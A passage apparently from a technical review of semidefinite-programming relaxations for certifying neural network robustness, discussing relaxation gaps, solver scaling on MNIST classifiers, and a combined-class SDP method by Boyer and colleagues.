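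Zhang and colleagues report that their certificate never accepted a suboptimal solution. The certificate search ran out of time in 0.075 per cent of queries, too few to affect the overall result. The paper's plots of error against network size leave out runs that ended at a local optimum, so they show the relaxation's error when the solver succeeds rather than the error a user should expect from one run.

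Two failures in so many instances is very few, but the count depends on how the networks were drawn. Uniform random weights on one lopsided box may rarely produce the patterns that cause a gap, and trained networks do not have uniform random weights. The doubly nonnegative relaxation can fail even on networks smaller than the base network, since the earlier two-neuron example has a gap of at least 0.16.

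### Where exact answers run out

The exact comparisons cover only networks with two inputs, while the MNIST classifiers have hundreds. On Chiu and Zhang's adversarially trained network, which has 200 hidden neurons, branch and bound did not certify 102 images that survived the attack. Computing the exact minimum margin is generally harder than deciding whether it is positive.

The doubly nonnegative relaxation is hard to solve at that scale. Zhang and colleagues timed it on artificial networks with $k$ inputs, $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons and $k$ outputs. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k=11$ (121 hidden neurons), while the low-rank method scaled much better. These runs are not evidence of tightness, because the input set was a single point. The input bounds then force every input vector onto the line through $\mathbf e$, so the relaxation is exact for any weights.

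Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, replace the separate SDPs for each wrong class with a single one. Binary variables select the wrong class that comes closest to outscoring the correct one, and the exact optimum of this combined problem is the smallest margin over all wrong classes. They consider computing this optimum impractical even for small networks, so they compare their method with other verifiers rather than with exact values.

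Boyer and colleagues' approach also changes which gap one would have to measure, because combining the wrong classes into one relaxation can add looseness. The binary variables can take fractional values in the relaxation. If the constraints are otherwise the same, any feasible matrix for one wrong class is also feasible for the combined relaxation, so the combined bound is at most the smallest of the separate bounds. Boyer and colleagues try to limit the additional looseness with extra constraints.

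Even on small networks, a numerical match does not prove equality, because solver tolerances can hide a small gap, as with the single neuron on $[-3.01,1]$. A gap that small matters for verification only if the true margin is equally small.
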